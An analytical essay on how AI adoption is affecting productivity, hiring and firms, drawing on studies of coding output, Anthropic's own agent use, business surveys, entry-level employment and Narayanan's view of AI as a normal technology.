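Even in programming, where AI is used most, much of the extra activity doesn't lead to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of new software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match.

Releases can grow much less than coding speed because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they release about 1.3 times as many programs. Downloads matter too, because a program that nobody uses adds almost nothing to the economy.

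Anthropic has had a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People's attention has become the bottleneck, and employees now build tools just to keep track of the agents.

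Anthropic's employees still produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But demand for Claude was growing extremely fast, which would have made sales easier to close even without AI. Anthropic also has a strong incentive to make its product look useful, though its records of its own agents and staff give it evidence that few outsiders have.

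At most companies, the benefits of AI are clearer in individual employees' work than in earnings. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% called the effect significant and put it at 5% of earnings or more.

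The respondents most often reported that AI lowered costs in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing, although agents were more common in software and IT. This may be because managers can have faster programmers build more software instead of cutting the budget. The cost of moving a crate is also easier to measure than the value of a new software feature.

Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects. Nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Growth in American output per hour varies a lot from year to year, so an effect of half a point would be hard to find in the national statistics at first.

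The executives may be underestimating AI's future effect, since models have improved a great deal since the survey. But we would expect light use to have had only a small effect so far. Someone who works 40 hours a week and uses AI for 1.5 of them produces less than 4% more, even if AI doubles their speed during that time.

### Few layoffs, but fewer beginners

Managers have expected more job losses than they have seen. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, about half as many said it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%. Among AI-using small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% said AI hadn't changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added some.

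Companies seem more willing to leave a post empty than to lay someone off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which studied 58 businesses, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Only two companies said AI had completely replaced a role and someone had lost their job as a result, according to Under30CEO. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support it, and nine had cut work they used to contract out.

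Press accounts of the study disagree on how many companies cut hiring. Under30CEO reports that about two thirds of the companies hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, but TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* puts the share that reduced hiring at around 11%. They may be counting different things. The companies were all existing Claude customers, and TechRadar notes that the study left out any that had tried Claude and given up on it.

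If employers mainly cut hiring, young people should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

This is compatible with surveys in which executives report no effect on jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are in their early twenties. If it ends up with 19% fewer young employees because it doesn't replace everyone who leaves or moves up, it has lost nine or ten people, about 1% of its staff. An executive might miss this or put it down to a slow year, but someone leaving university would find it much harder to get a first job.

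The gap may have causes other than AI, such as remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff rarely meet might prefer to hire people who already know the work. Remote work also lets a company hire an experienced person in a cheaper city or country instead of a local graduate. It became common in 2020, but employers may have taken several years to change how they hire, so the timing of the gap doesn't show whether AI or remote work caused it.

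Economists could test whether remote work explains the shift from young to experienced workers by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If the shift occurred only in the jobs more exposed to AI, remote work would be an unlikely explanation. A shift in both groups would point to remote work or some other common cause.

Anthropic's hiring gives some support to the AI explanation. Wilmers and colleagues report that the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring fell as its AI agents' working hours grew rapidly. Hiring managers also put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. But this is one very unusual company, and it could have changed its hiring for other reasons as it grew.

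Workers seem to expect the same pattern. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, which is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by only 0.7% over three years, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

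### Why use lags behind ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture Narayanan gave in July 2026, divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, the first users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations rebuild their work around them.

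The last stage is the slowest. Narayanan expects it to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. He compares companies that try to replace an employee with an AI agent to factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else.

The interviews with Claude's customers support part of this argument, since the most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces. The Census figures also show gradual growth, and businesses have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about 9% were using it in June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it by the end of June.

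However, AI is still spreading faster than electric motors did. The share of firms using AI has risen by about eight percentage points a year under the broader question. At that pace, it would reach half in late 2029, three years after reaching a quarter. Electric motors took about ten years to go from a quarter of American factories' driving capacity to half. The comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot for help, while a factory had to install the motors.

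AI agents could shorten the last stage by doing some of the reorganising. Narayanan speculates that companies may eventually write most of their own software instead of buying it, and describes this as the kind of change that takes decades. But 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had already decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This was most common in technology companies, followed closely by health care. Skipping one purchase is a much smaller change than reorganising an industry, but these companies didn't have to wait for a supplier to develop what they needed.

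People can delay automation even if agents do all the technical work. One company in Anthropic's interviews tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. It needed the reviewers' knowledge to make the system work, but they had little reason to share it. They resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate. A better model might eventually work without their help.

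Narayanan makes an exception for AI that improves itself, which he thinks could make the future unlike the past. But he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, AI companies could automate their own research years before most offices change.

Anthropic reorganised much of its own work around agents within a couple of years, which suggests that adoption doesn't have to take decades everywhere. But it is a young company with few old systems and a staff that builds AI. Yotzov and colleagues also found higher AI use among younger and more productive firms. If new firms adapt much faster, AI may spread partly by helping them take customers from older ones. That could happen quickly in software or marketing, but it would take longer in hospitals, schools and public offices, where new competitors rarely appear.
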